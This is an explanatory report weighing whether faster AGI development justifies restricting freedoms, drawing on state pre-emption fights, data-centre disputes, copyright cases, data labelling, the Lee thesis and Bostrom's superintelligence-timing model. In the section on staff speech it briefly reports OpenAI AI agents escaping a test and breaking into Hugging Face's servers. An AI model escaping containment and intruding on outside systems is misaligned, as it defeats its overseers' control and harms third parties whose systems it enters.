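# Should Advanced AI Development Take Priority over Individual and Collective Freedom?

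## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can do. Several large companies are trying to build it. Some people who expect it to bring great benefits, such as an end to poverty or most disease, think society should build it as fast as possible and accept limits on freedom to do so. Others think the freedom of individuals and of whole peoples should come first, even if that delays AGI. The dispute is partly about technology and partly about how much liberty a society may ask its members to give up now for a better future, which is an old problem in political philosophy.

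Breck Yunits's short blog essay *Live Free or AGI* (2023) contrasts New Hampshire's motto, "Live Free or Die", with one he thinks fits the technology industry, "AGI or Die". People who live by "AGI or Die" treat freedom as secondary and favour whatever leads soonest to the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. They see the internet and Wikipedia as steps towards AGI, while Yunits would rather see them as tools that help more people live free. People who live by "Live Free or Die" can still work on AGI, but they accept that "we'll get there when we get there" and care more about expanding freedom on the way. Yunits does not want children in the global South exploited so that South San Francisco can move faster.

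He then gives two arguments for the other side. The first is that people need economic freedom above all, and AGI may be the best way to bring it to everyone, so people should work for the system now and get their freedom later. Yunits does not rule this out, but he asks what would ensure that they got the freedom they were promised. He also fears that a race for AGI could end in a world war that would kill many people. The second argument is that an autocracy might build AGI first and conquer the free societies. He takes that threat seriously and replies that free societies could challenge and liberate autocracies before then. This reply is the weakest part of the essay, because confronting a nuclear-armed autocracy carries much the same risk of war as the race for AGI.

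His conclusion is "Live Free or Die. Maybe AGI." He would be glad to see the Singularity but thinks it would be no great loss if it never came, and he doesn't think AGI is "the dominant term we should optimize for". The essay is an opinion piece and offers no evidence. It also omits the strongest objection to "no big deal", which is that people will die of things AGI might have cured. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since made those deaths central to a model of when to build superintelligence.

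### AGI and superintelligence

Nobody has settled what counts as AGI. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) compared the definitions in use and found that they rest on incompatible ideas of what is worth building. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak's test is whether a machine can walk into an average American home and make coffee. Each definition picks out some human activities as the ones that matter, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that this choice is political and ethical even when engineers present it as technical.

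A society that gives up freedoms to reach AGI, as the charter defines it, is trading them for economic output. The definition doesn't specify who owns the systems or who shares in what they produce, though the charter says separately that AGI should benefit everyone.

This report defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work. The definition excludes physical tasks, such as making coffee, and doesn't cover whether the result is good. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. Many of the larger hopes, such as cures that no human team could find, depend on superintelligence, and so do many of the larger fears. People who want to hurry often treat AGI and superintelligence as one event because they expect AGI to take over AI research and produce superintelligence soon afterwards.

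### Four kinds of freedom

"Freedom" is no clearer a word than "AGI". Take a woman who wants to cycle to work.

She has *negative freedom* when others do not prevent her from acting as she chooses. No law bans bicycles, and nobody blocks the road.

*Positive freedom* is having the means and capacity to direct one's own life. To have the positive freedom to cycle, a person needs a bicycle and the ability to ride it. If she has an open road and no bicycle, she has negative freedom but cannot do much with it.

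*Non-domination* means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with you, even power they never use. Suppose the road crosses a private estate. The owner waves her through every morning but could lock the gate tomorrow without giving a reason. She gets to work on time, on her own bicycle, but she still depends on his goodwill. She may well hesitate to criticise him in public. Philip Pettit is the philosopher most closely associated with this idea of freedom.

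*Collective self-determination* is a people's ability to decide its own laws and future together. A town has it if the residents decide among themselves who may use the road. If a distant ministry designs an excellent cycle network and imposes it, the town loses its say even though cycling there improves.

One of the four kinds of freedom can rise while another falls. The estate owner could buy everyone in town an electric bicycle and keep the key to the gate. The townspeople would have much more positive freedom, but they would be as much in his power as before, perhaps more, since more of them would rely on the road.

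The "economic freedom" in Yunits's first argument is mostly positive freedom. An AGI that made everybody rich would provide it, but a company or a government might control that AGI. People could then have the means to do more of what they want and still be unfree in relation to whoever controls it.

### Four meanings of "priority"

"AI first" can also mean several things, which lead to different decisions. Suppose a government has four plans. Under each, it builds AGI first and lifts its restrictions afterwards. The plans differ in how harsh the restrictions are and how soon AGI comes. The freedom score, out of 100, measures how free the population would be over the next thirty years as a whole. The numbers are invented.

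| Plan | Years until AGI | Freedom score | Meaning of "AI first" that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 30 | Lexical ranking |
| B | 7 | 60 | Heavier weight |
| C | 10 | 75 | Side constraint |
| D | 15 | 90 | First in time only |

In a *lexical ranking*, no amount of the lower value can compensate for a loss of the higher one. A government that ranks AGI lexically above freedom picks plan A because A is fastest, and it would still pick A if A's freedom score were 1. Freedom affects the choice only when plans are tied for fastest.

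*Heavier weight* allows trade-offs at some exchange rate. If each year of waiting counts as much as ten points of freedom, plan A scores 30 − 50 = −20, plan B 60 − 70 = −10, plan C 75 − 100 = −25 and plan D 90 − 150 = −60, so B scores highest. The result depends on the rate. At two points a year D would score highest, and at twenty A would, so two people can agree that AGI deserves extra weight and still disagree about nearly every actual policy.

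A *side constraint* limits how a society may pursue any of its goals, and is not itself something to maximise. The rule might be that no policy may delay AGI past the ten-year mark, perhaps because the generals expect a rival to have it by then. The government then chooses the plan that allows the most freedom within that limit, which is plan C.

*First in time only* means that AGI comes earlier in the sequence but has no extra importance. Freedom is the goal and AGI is a step towards it. All four plans follow that order, so the best one is the freest, which is D, the slowest plan.

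So the same slogan can recommend the fastest plan or the slowest one. This matters because the most attractive argument for "AI first", the one about economic freedom for all, is about order in time, with freedom as the goal. Someone who starts from that argument and ends up opposing anything that slows AGI down has moved to a lexical ranking without arguing for it. A lexical ranking of AGI is also hard to defend, because people want AGI for what it would do, and it would be strange to rank a tool above all the ends it serves.

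Arguments for putting freedom first have the same ambiguity. Yunits writes that living free is "more important than life itself", which sounds like a lexical ranking. John Rawls gave the basic liberties roughly that kind of priority over economic gains. But Yunits's conclusion, that AGI should not be the dominant term, is much weaker, since a person could accept it and still give AGI a lot of weight.

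It is more natural to treat freedom as a side constraint than to treat AGI as one. An essay on the blog No Set Gauge contrasts two moral outlooks, using the admittedly rough labels "utilitarian" and "liberal". The utilitarian maximises welfare by whatever means that takes, while the liberal gives everyone a boundary that others may not cross and otherwise lets people do as they like. The two mostly agree in ordinary life, where women's rights, for instance, serve both. They conflict in extreme conditions, and the writer worries that very powerful AI could create such conditions. Suppose that plans A and B in the table involve jailing people who criticise data centres. A constraint against jailing critics rules out both plans, so even a government obsessed with speed has to settle for C.

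The blogger also sees problems with this view. It is hard to say where one person's boundary ends, and technology can change what a boundary protects. Letting people own unlimited computing power may be harmless today but could be harmful once someone can use it to simulate and torture minds. A list of inviolable rights, fixed now, could itself become a kind of lock-in, a state of affairs that is practically impossible to reverse.

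### Why the question is practical now

As of December 2026, governments already in office may well have to make this choice. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the best-known measure of AI progress for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. This measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for the model Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, with a margin of error from about 5 to 66 hours. The November update found that the horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published new forecasts for the AI Futures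 Project, a forecasting group, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They put the chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65%, and such AI would be AGI on the definition above.

The forecast could easily be too early. It relies most on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which put progress at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, at about twice its historical rate. METR said anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. Models are also weaker at tasks that call for judgement. METR had them design new evaluations, and its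 staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons projected from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

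These are good reasons to doubt the year 2027, but weaker reasons to put the question off. Governments are already making decisions about land and electricity for data centres and about who may build what, and AGI arriving five years later would do little to change that. A short timeline also does not by itself favour "AI first". Lifland and colleagues expect AGI sooner than almost anyone, yet they want the industry to pause or slow down because they think companies are not on track to make such systems safe.

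### What "AI first" has to assume

The case for restricting freedom to reach AGI sooner rests on five premises, though not every version needs all of them. Someone can argue from the lives AGI would save or from competition with rivals without relying on both. Someone who ranked AGI above any amount of freedom could skip the last two premises, because no loss of freedom would then need to be compensated for.

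1. **Restrictions speed AI up.** If overriding local objections or silencing critics does not bring AGI closer, people lose their freedom and get nothing for it.
2. **Delay is very costly.** There has to be something that a few years' wait would destroy, most obviously the lives of people who die before the cures arrive.
3. **Rivals would otherwise win.** A free society that holds back must face a real prospect of living under an autocracy that did not, and going faster must actually reduce that prospect.
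4. **Liberty may be traded for later liberty.** Even a trade that leaves people freer on balance may be wrong, particularly if the ones who give up their freedom are not the ones who get it back.
5. **Whoever holds power will keep the promise.** This is Yunits's worry about reneging. Once AGI exists, the people who control it may no longer need the workers and citizens to whom they promised freedom, and those citizens may have no means left of holding them to it.

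## Which freedoms AI development restricts, and whether this speeds it up

The first premise, that restrictions speed up AI development, can be tested against restrictions that already exist. These are far smaller than suspending elections for the sake of AGI, and each affects a particular group of people. Those who impose them don't always give AI progress as the reason.

| Who loses a freedom | Who takes it, and on what authority | Is AI progress the stated reason? | End date |
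|---|---|---|---|
| US states that want to regulate AI | The president, through an executive order, lawsuits and conditions on grants | Yes | None, only "until" a national standard exists |
| Towns that don't want a data centre | State legislatures, by statute; developers, through the courts | Partly in West Virginia; no in Michigan | None, and the buildings stay |
| Authors and artists | AI companies, relying on an exception in copyright law | Companies say so; judges apply another test | None |
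| Data-labelling workers | Contractors, through terms of employment | No | None; secrecy can outlast the job |
| Staff of AI companies | Employers, through confidentiality rules and dismissal | No | None |

### State laws

Federal law in the United States can override state law, which lawyers call pre-emption. In 2025 Congress considered barring the states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1. That December the technology industry tried to get a similar provision into the annual defence bill and apparently failed, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). President Trump then signed an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which describes the country as being in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" and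 says that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and told the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" ones and make the states that have them ineligible for some federal broadband money.

States began to give way before any court had ruled. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, although the Commerce Department had missed its own deadline for naming the state laws it considered onerous. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May while lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department were pending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase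 State AI* (2026). EPIC says the new version drops many safety and testing requirements, and argues that a president has no authority to cancel state laws. It may well be right about the law, but Virginia's legislators changed course even though nothing had yet blocked them from acting.

Congress has a better claim to make this decision, since voters in every state elect it. In June two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a draft bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It is the only proposal here that sets a date for restoring the states' freedom to enforce these laws. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states still opposed it, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption*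 (2026). Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The summary includes no end date. In November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, and Congress has not passed any version.

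Any delay caused by these state laws is hard to detect. California's safety law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* (2026) explains that the law lets developers write and change their own safety standards if they do so openly and in good faith. Several of the leading companies have their headquarters in California, and METR's measurements since the law took effect show no slowdown. Stricter laws might cause more delay, and Trump's point about start-ups could be true even if the laws barely affect the largest companies. But the order includes no estimate of the delay.

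### Data centres

Overriding local control over data centres is most likely to save time, because a county can stop a company from building the facilities it needs to train models. *West Virginia Code §5B-2-21B*, a 2025 law, exempts data centres that the state certifies as "high impact" from county and municipal rules on zoning, noise, lighting and land use. The state also takes 70% of the tax revenue, according to News From The States. Supporters mostly promised jobs and development, but Governor Patrick Morrisey also spoke of putting West Virginia at the centre of AI, according to Conservation West Virginia, which opposes the law.

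In Saline Township, Michigan, a developer overcame a local vote against a data centre without the help of a special law. In September 2025 the board of the township, which has about 2,200 residents, voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for the project. Two days later the developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued, as Inside Climate News reported, accusing the township of exclusionary zoning, which means unfairly limiting what owners may build on their land. The board settled within weeks. The settlement let the $7 billion project, backed by Oracle and OpenAI, go ahead and gave the township $4 million for farmland preservation, $2 million for a community fund and $8 million for local fire services, according to Planet Detroit (2025). A resident asked to join the case, saying the board had never voted on the settlement in public, but a judge refused. In January the board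 reversed its court-ordered rezoning, which frustrated residents who had wanted a referendum on it, but construction could still proceed under the settlement, as ClickOnDetroit (2026) reported.

The landowners in Saline wanted to use their own land, which is a claim to negative freedom, while the township wanted to decide collectively what its farmland was for. AI progress played no part in the legal argument between them. Someone who puts "freedom first" still has to choose between the landowners' freedom and the township's.

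Elsewhere, towns are succeeding in restricting data centres. *Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) reports more than 300 local moratoriums in force across 45 states. In November's elections, voters approved 33 of the 34 local measures that would restrict data centres and rejected all 13 that would help them. *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) gives a different count for November, with more than 40 measures passed. It also cites an estimate that at least 106 data centres, representing about $198 billion of planned investment, were blocked or delayed amid local opposition in the first half of the year.

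These figures overstate the delay to AI by an unknown amount. A company that loses one site can often build at another, and some of the towns with moratoriums, such as Oshkosh in Wisconsin, had no proposed data centre to block. Still, a government that took away local vetoes would probably get more computing power sooner. The federal government has mostly left those vetoes in place. Trump ordered faster federal reviews in 2025, and on 3 December 2026 he signed a law that tightens permitting deadlines, but most data centres stand on private land and need state and local approval. In August he said that communities that refuse data centres would "end up being backwards and poor". Liu and colleagues suggest that the new law could intensify the backlash.

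Developers could also try harder to persuade residents to agree. Amazon no longer circulates secrecy agreements for its projects, and Jacob Hochard, an economist at the University of Wyoming, expects companies to offer visible benefits such as roads or a school. The payments that Planet Detroit lists in the Saline settlement total $14 million, or 0.2% of the project's cost, so the developer could pay much more and still find building worthwhile. Money won't persuade everyone, since people also object to data centres' noise and water use, but nobody has shown that coercion is faster than a generous offer.

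### Creative work

AI companies have trained their models on books, articles and pictures, mostly without asking. Their legal defence in the United States is fair use, an exception that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The case law is unsettled, as The Rio Times sets out in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Two California judges accepted the defence in June 2025, but one said that such copying will often be illegal. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected it for ROSS Intelligence, which had used the legal publisher Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use remains open. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books, and the settlement received final approval in July.

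AI companies appeal to AI progress when they defend training on copyrighted work. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that the AI race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked while American developers lost fair use. But judges deciding fair use mainly consider whether the new use transforms the work and whether it harms the market for the original. If the companies win, authors will permanently lose control over whether AI is trained on their work.

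Whether authors lose a *freedom* is less clear than in the other cases. Copyright itself restricts other people from copying, so narrowing it gives everyone else more negative freedom. Authors do lose a say over how their work is used, sometimes by a product that competes with them. Wikipedia has a related problem, even though its volunteers allow reuse. Stanger (2026) notes in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* that the site's human readership has fallen while the bandwidth AI crawlers consume has risen by 50%.

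If AI companies had to ask permission to use people's work, the payments would hardly slow them down. Anthropic's settlement works out at roughly $3,000 a book, and the total is about a fifth of one per cent of the $700 billion that Stanger expects the largest cloud companies to spend on infrastructure this year. Finding the owners would be the bigger obstacle. An AI company can license a million articles from a publisher in one contract, but it can't negotiate with everyone who ever posted on a forum. Requiring each owner's consent might therefore cause real delay, while collective licensing, in which one body collects payment for many owners, might cause very little.

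### Data labelling

Models also learn from people who write examples, rank answers and mark harmful text. In 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya employed by Sama, an outsourcing company, had taken home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling passages about sexual abuse, torture and suicide, so that OpenAI could build a filter for such material. In 2025 the labour-rights group Equidem published *Scroll. Click. Suffer.*, based on interviews with data labellers and content moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines. It described psychological harm, and confidentiality agreements that left workers afraid to talk about it.

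These workers are free in the negative sense, because no government forces them to do this work. They are less free in the other senses. A person with few other job options has little positive freedom to refuse, and one whose contractor can drop her without explanation is subject to unchecked power. This is close to the exploitation that Yunits objected to.

Employers don't defend the low pay as a way to reach AGI sooner, and that would be a poor defence. As models improved, companies began to need doctors, lawyers and programmers to train them. Mercor, a firm that recruits such experts, said in 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. AI companies paid that and did not slow down. Paying workers in Nairobi two or three dollars more an hour probably wouldn't have stopped them either.

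### What staff may say

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation and that Korbak was METR's technical contact.

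OpenAI says that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email, using access she had been given for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believes they lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. In a joint letter, the three deny leaking to the press and write that colleagues are now afraid to speak.

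Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the dismissed employees are not neutral witnesses. But the dismissals could frighten the remaining staff even if all of the dismissals were justified. Employees who don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong will avoid anything like it, including, in this case, talking frankly to an outside auditor.

OpenAI's stated reason was trust, and it did not mention speed. Confidentiality has some connection with speed, because a company that can't keep secrets has less reason to pay for discoveries. But when engineers hesitate to report that a safeguard doesn't work, the company learns about it later, possibly from an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Obernolte and Trahan seem to have recognized this, since their June draft would also have protected AI workers who report violations.

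### The Lee thesis

The idea that people must give up some liberty to progress faster is older than AI. Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, said that a developing country needs "discipline more than democracy". In *Development as Freedom* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen uses the name *Lee thesis* for the general claim that civil and political liberties hold back economic growth, so a poor country does better without them until it is richer.

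Sen replies that this evidence is selective. People who cite Singapore or China overlook Botswana, a democracy that was for decades among the fastest-growing countries in the world, and studies of many countries had found no clear relation between democracy and growth in either direction. He attributes East Asia's growth to policies such as schooling, land reform, openness to trade and public support for exporters, all of which a government can pursue without jailing its critics. He also points out that no substantial famine has ever struck a functioning democracy with a free press. Rulers who face elections and a free press learn early that people are starving and have a strong reason to act. China had neither during the famine of 1958–61, which killed tens of millions.

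Sen's last reply is that freedom is itself part of development, so a country that grew richer by silencing its people would have developed in one respect and gone backwards in another. Someone could accept this and still think the trade worthwhile, but they could no longer call it a pure gain.

### Democracy and growth

Better data have appeared since Sen wrote. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Daron Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and James Robinson followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and asked what happened to income per head after a country became a democracy. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because countries tend to democratise during a slump, and some recovery would follow anyway. Their main model therefore takes account of each country's income in the previous four years:

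*y*(*i*,*t*) = β*D*(*i*,*t*) + γ₁*y*(*i*,*t*−1) + … + γ₄*y*(*i*,*t*−4) + α(*i*) + δ(*t*) + error

Here *y* is the logarithm of income per head in country *i* and year *t*, and *D* is 1 for a democracy and 0 otherwise. α accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as geography, and δ accounts for whatever affected the whole world that year. They estimated β, the gain in the first year, at about 0.8%. Most of a gain carries over into the next year, because the γ terms add up to about 0.963, so the long-run effect is 0.8 / (1 − 0.963), or a little over 20%. A second method, which used waves of democratisation among a country's neighbours to predict its own, also gave a positive effect.

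The main criticism is that countries don't become democracies at random. A reforming government might bring in both elections and better economic policy, and the model would count all the resulting growth as an effect of the elections. Waves don't fully solve this, since whatever spreads democracy through a region may spread trade as well. Markus Eberhardt, in *Democracy, growth, heterogeneity, and robustness* (2022), objected to assuming one effect for all countries, and found a smaller but still positive average when he let it vary. Kosuke Imai, In Song Kim and Erik Wang (2023) compared each country with others that had a similar recent history. They found little benefit in the first few years after democratisation, but a loss after a return to autocracy. Another error makes the benefit of democracy look too small. Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with countries' brightness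 at night and concluded that autocracies exaggerate their growth by about a third.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, but the Lee thesis is true only if democracy harms growth, and there is little sign that it does. This is fairly strong evidence against a general rule that less freedom means faster growth. It is much weaker evidence about AI, because Acemoglu and his colleagues measured whole political systems, and a country can override a township or weaken copyright and still be a democracy by any index.

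### The United States and China

People who argue about AI often compare the United States and China rather than use statistics. American companies make the strongest models. The best Chinese models are some months behind, though China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If restricting freedom sped up AI development, China, the less free of the two, would presumably be ahead.

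This comparison proves very little, because the two countries differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, so nobody knows how Chinese companies would have done with equal hardware. American companies also started with more capital. Someone who favours the Lee thesis could say that China got this close because its government can direct land, power and money, while a sceptic could say it would have got further with a freer press and freer courts.

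Nor are the two a clean contrast. China's internet regulator reviews models before the public can use them. Since June the US government has had a voluntary arrangement for early access to frontier models, with classified tests to decide which ones it covers, and Stanger thinks the two systems are uncomfortably alike. She argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but cannot beat it at centralisation. (Whether the contest justifies restrictions is a separate argument.)

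Freedom of movement does seem to have helped the United States. MacroPolo, a research group, studied researchers whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top fifth of researchers, 47% had earned their first degree in China, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China.

### One project chosen by the state

A defender of restrictions could accept all of this and still reasonably reply that a single project is easier to command than economic growth, which a government can't order because it results from millions of people deciding what to make. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit in 1957, before the richer and freer United States. The usual example is the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built an atomic bomb in about three years. The army took land in Tennessee and Washington State and moved out several thousand residents,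 some with only weeks to leave. It kept the project's purpose secret from most of the workers and nearly all of Congress.

The Manhattan Project was fast, but it is less clear which restrictions sped it up. Taking the land probably saved months. Secrecy had a military purpose, but it hindered work inside the project. General Leslie Groves wanted scientists to know only what their own task required, and Robert Oppenheimer got him to allow open discussion at the Los Alamos laboratory because the physicists needed one another's ideas. The physicist Leo Szilard complained that the limits on sharing information had delayed the bomb. Much of the speed came from money, about $2 billion at the time, and from scientists who had fled Europe. Germany had far less freedom and a head start in nuclear physics, but it had driven out many of the people who might have helped, and it never built a working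 reactor.

The premise that restricting freedom speeds up AI development holds up best for land and electricity, which AI needs in large amounts, as the Manhattan Project did. The two are less alike in other ways. The army knew what it was building and could tell from one test in July 1945 whether it worked. AI developers disagree about what AGI is, and they find their mistakes through users, rivals, outside testers and their own staff. A government could seize farmland for data centres without interfering with this process, but also silencing the testers and staff might well delay AGI.

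## The argument from lives saved

If some restrictions on freedom do bring AGI closer, as overriding a township's veto on a data centre might, the benefit depends on what people lose by waiting. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." He counts a death as a form of murder if AI could have prevented it and somebody held the AI back. He did not estimate how many people would die because of a delay, or compare that number with the deaths that AI might cause.

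*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) attempts that calculation. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, mostly from ageing and disease. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure most of what kills them, but he accepts that one that went wrong might kill everyone. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation could kill her, but without it she will probably die within months, so she might sensibly wait for a better surgeon, but not for long. Critics often compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers the surgical comparison because a person who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, whereas people who don't build superintelligence still face death from old age.

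A superintelligence would not stop all those deaths immediately, since new treatments need trials and factories. This weakens the argument less than it might seem to, because even if the cures took ten years to reach everyone, a one-year delay in developing superintelligence would still delay them by a year.

Bostrom's calculation uses a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. On this view, human extinction is terrible because some eight billion people would die early, and the billions who would never be born don't count as a further loss.

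### The break-even risk

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive now has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People who faced that risk for the rest of their lives would live another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

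(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. It uses four quantities:

- *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, here 1/40.
- *m*₁ is the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, here 1/1,400.
- *q*₀ is the quality of a year of life without superintelligence.
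- *q*₁ is the quality of a year of life after a successful launch.

Someone with a constant yearly chance *m* of dying lives another 1/*m* years on average. Without a launch, then, a person can expect *q*₀/*m*₀ years of life, adjusted for quality. With a launch she can expect (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. The second figure is larger when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The 97% figure depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would stop ageing. If it cured many diseases but did not affect ageing, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. That is still a far higher risk than almost anyone would accept from a medicine or an aeroplane.

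### How long to wait

People can also wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's next model, safety work cuts the risk by a fixed share every year. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but one in forty of the people alive at its start die before they can benefit. The best moment to launch comes when another year's fall in the risk would no longer make up for another year's deaths. Rearranging his formula gives the risk at which that happens:

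(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *r* is the rate of safety progress. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk of killing everyone has fallen to 18.6%. That takes eight months if the risk starts at 20% and 9.4 years if it starts at 50%.

Faster safety progress makes it worth waiting for a lower risk, but the wait may be shorter because the risk falls so quickly. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work halves it each year, the launch should wait 3.9 years, until the risk is about 3%. Very slow progress also favours an early launch, because waiting achieves so little. If safety work cuts the same starting risk by only 1% a year, the launch should happen at once.

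These waits are probably too short, because the model overstates near-term deaths. A constant death rate of one in forty would kill about 205 million people in the first year, more than three times as many as really die. The average person does have about 40 years left, but most deaths come in old age. If the death rate instead starts at its real level, about 0.75% a year, and rises slowly as today's population ages, the best wait in the 20% example grows from eight months to around ten years, and the risk at launch falls to about 7%. The 97% figure doesn't change, since it depends only on life expectancy. In his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, which is reasonable for a model this simple, but waiting ten years is a very different policy from waiting eight months.

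Bostrom then adds three complications, keeping each one as he adds the next. The table shows two cases at each step. In both, safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| Version of the model | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years count 3% less for each year of distance | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
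| Life after launch is also twice as good | None | 6.7 years |
| People are also averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The first complication is *discounting*, which means caring less about things the further off they are. It favours waiting, because most of the benefit of a 1,400-year life lies centuries away, while the danger of the launch is close. But if life after the launch would be much better, discounting can instead favour launching early, because impatient people want the better life soon.

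Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it at once. To account for this risk aversion, Bostrom assumes that each extra year of life adds a little less value than the one before, so that a life twice as long is worth about 1.7 times as much. This assumption changes the best date by only a year or two in the cases shown.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

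Safety research may speed up once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it in their work. Bostrom therefore separates the years before anyone can build AGI from a possible pause between building it and deploying it widely.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and safety work cuts it by 10% a year until AGI arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 10% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. If the arrival date is fixed, the best pause before launch lasts just under four months. If AGI could arrive sooner, the best plan would be to have it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 10%, compared with 8% on the slower plan, but people would get the benefits four years earlier.

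Bostrom's motto for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ship should cross the open sea quickly and then slow down in the harbour, where it can do the most damage. This part of the paper helps the case for "AI first" the most, because it gives even people who worry about safety a reason to hurry.

The motto depends on two assumptions that may well be false. The first is that the burst of safety progress will come. Nobody knows whether it will, and Bostrom chose his rates of progress for illustration. The second is that the leading developer will be able to pause. A developer that pauses alone can do so only until a rival catches up, and Bostrom says today's leads are a small number of months, while the pause in his example lasts 1.3 years. If the leading developer hurried to AGI and then deployed it without pausing, the risk in this example would be the full 20%.

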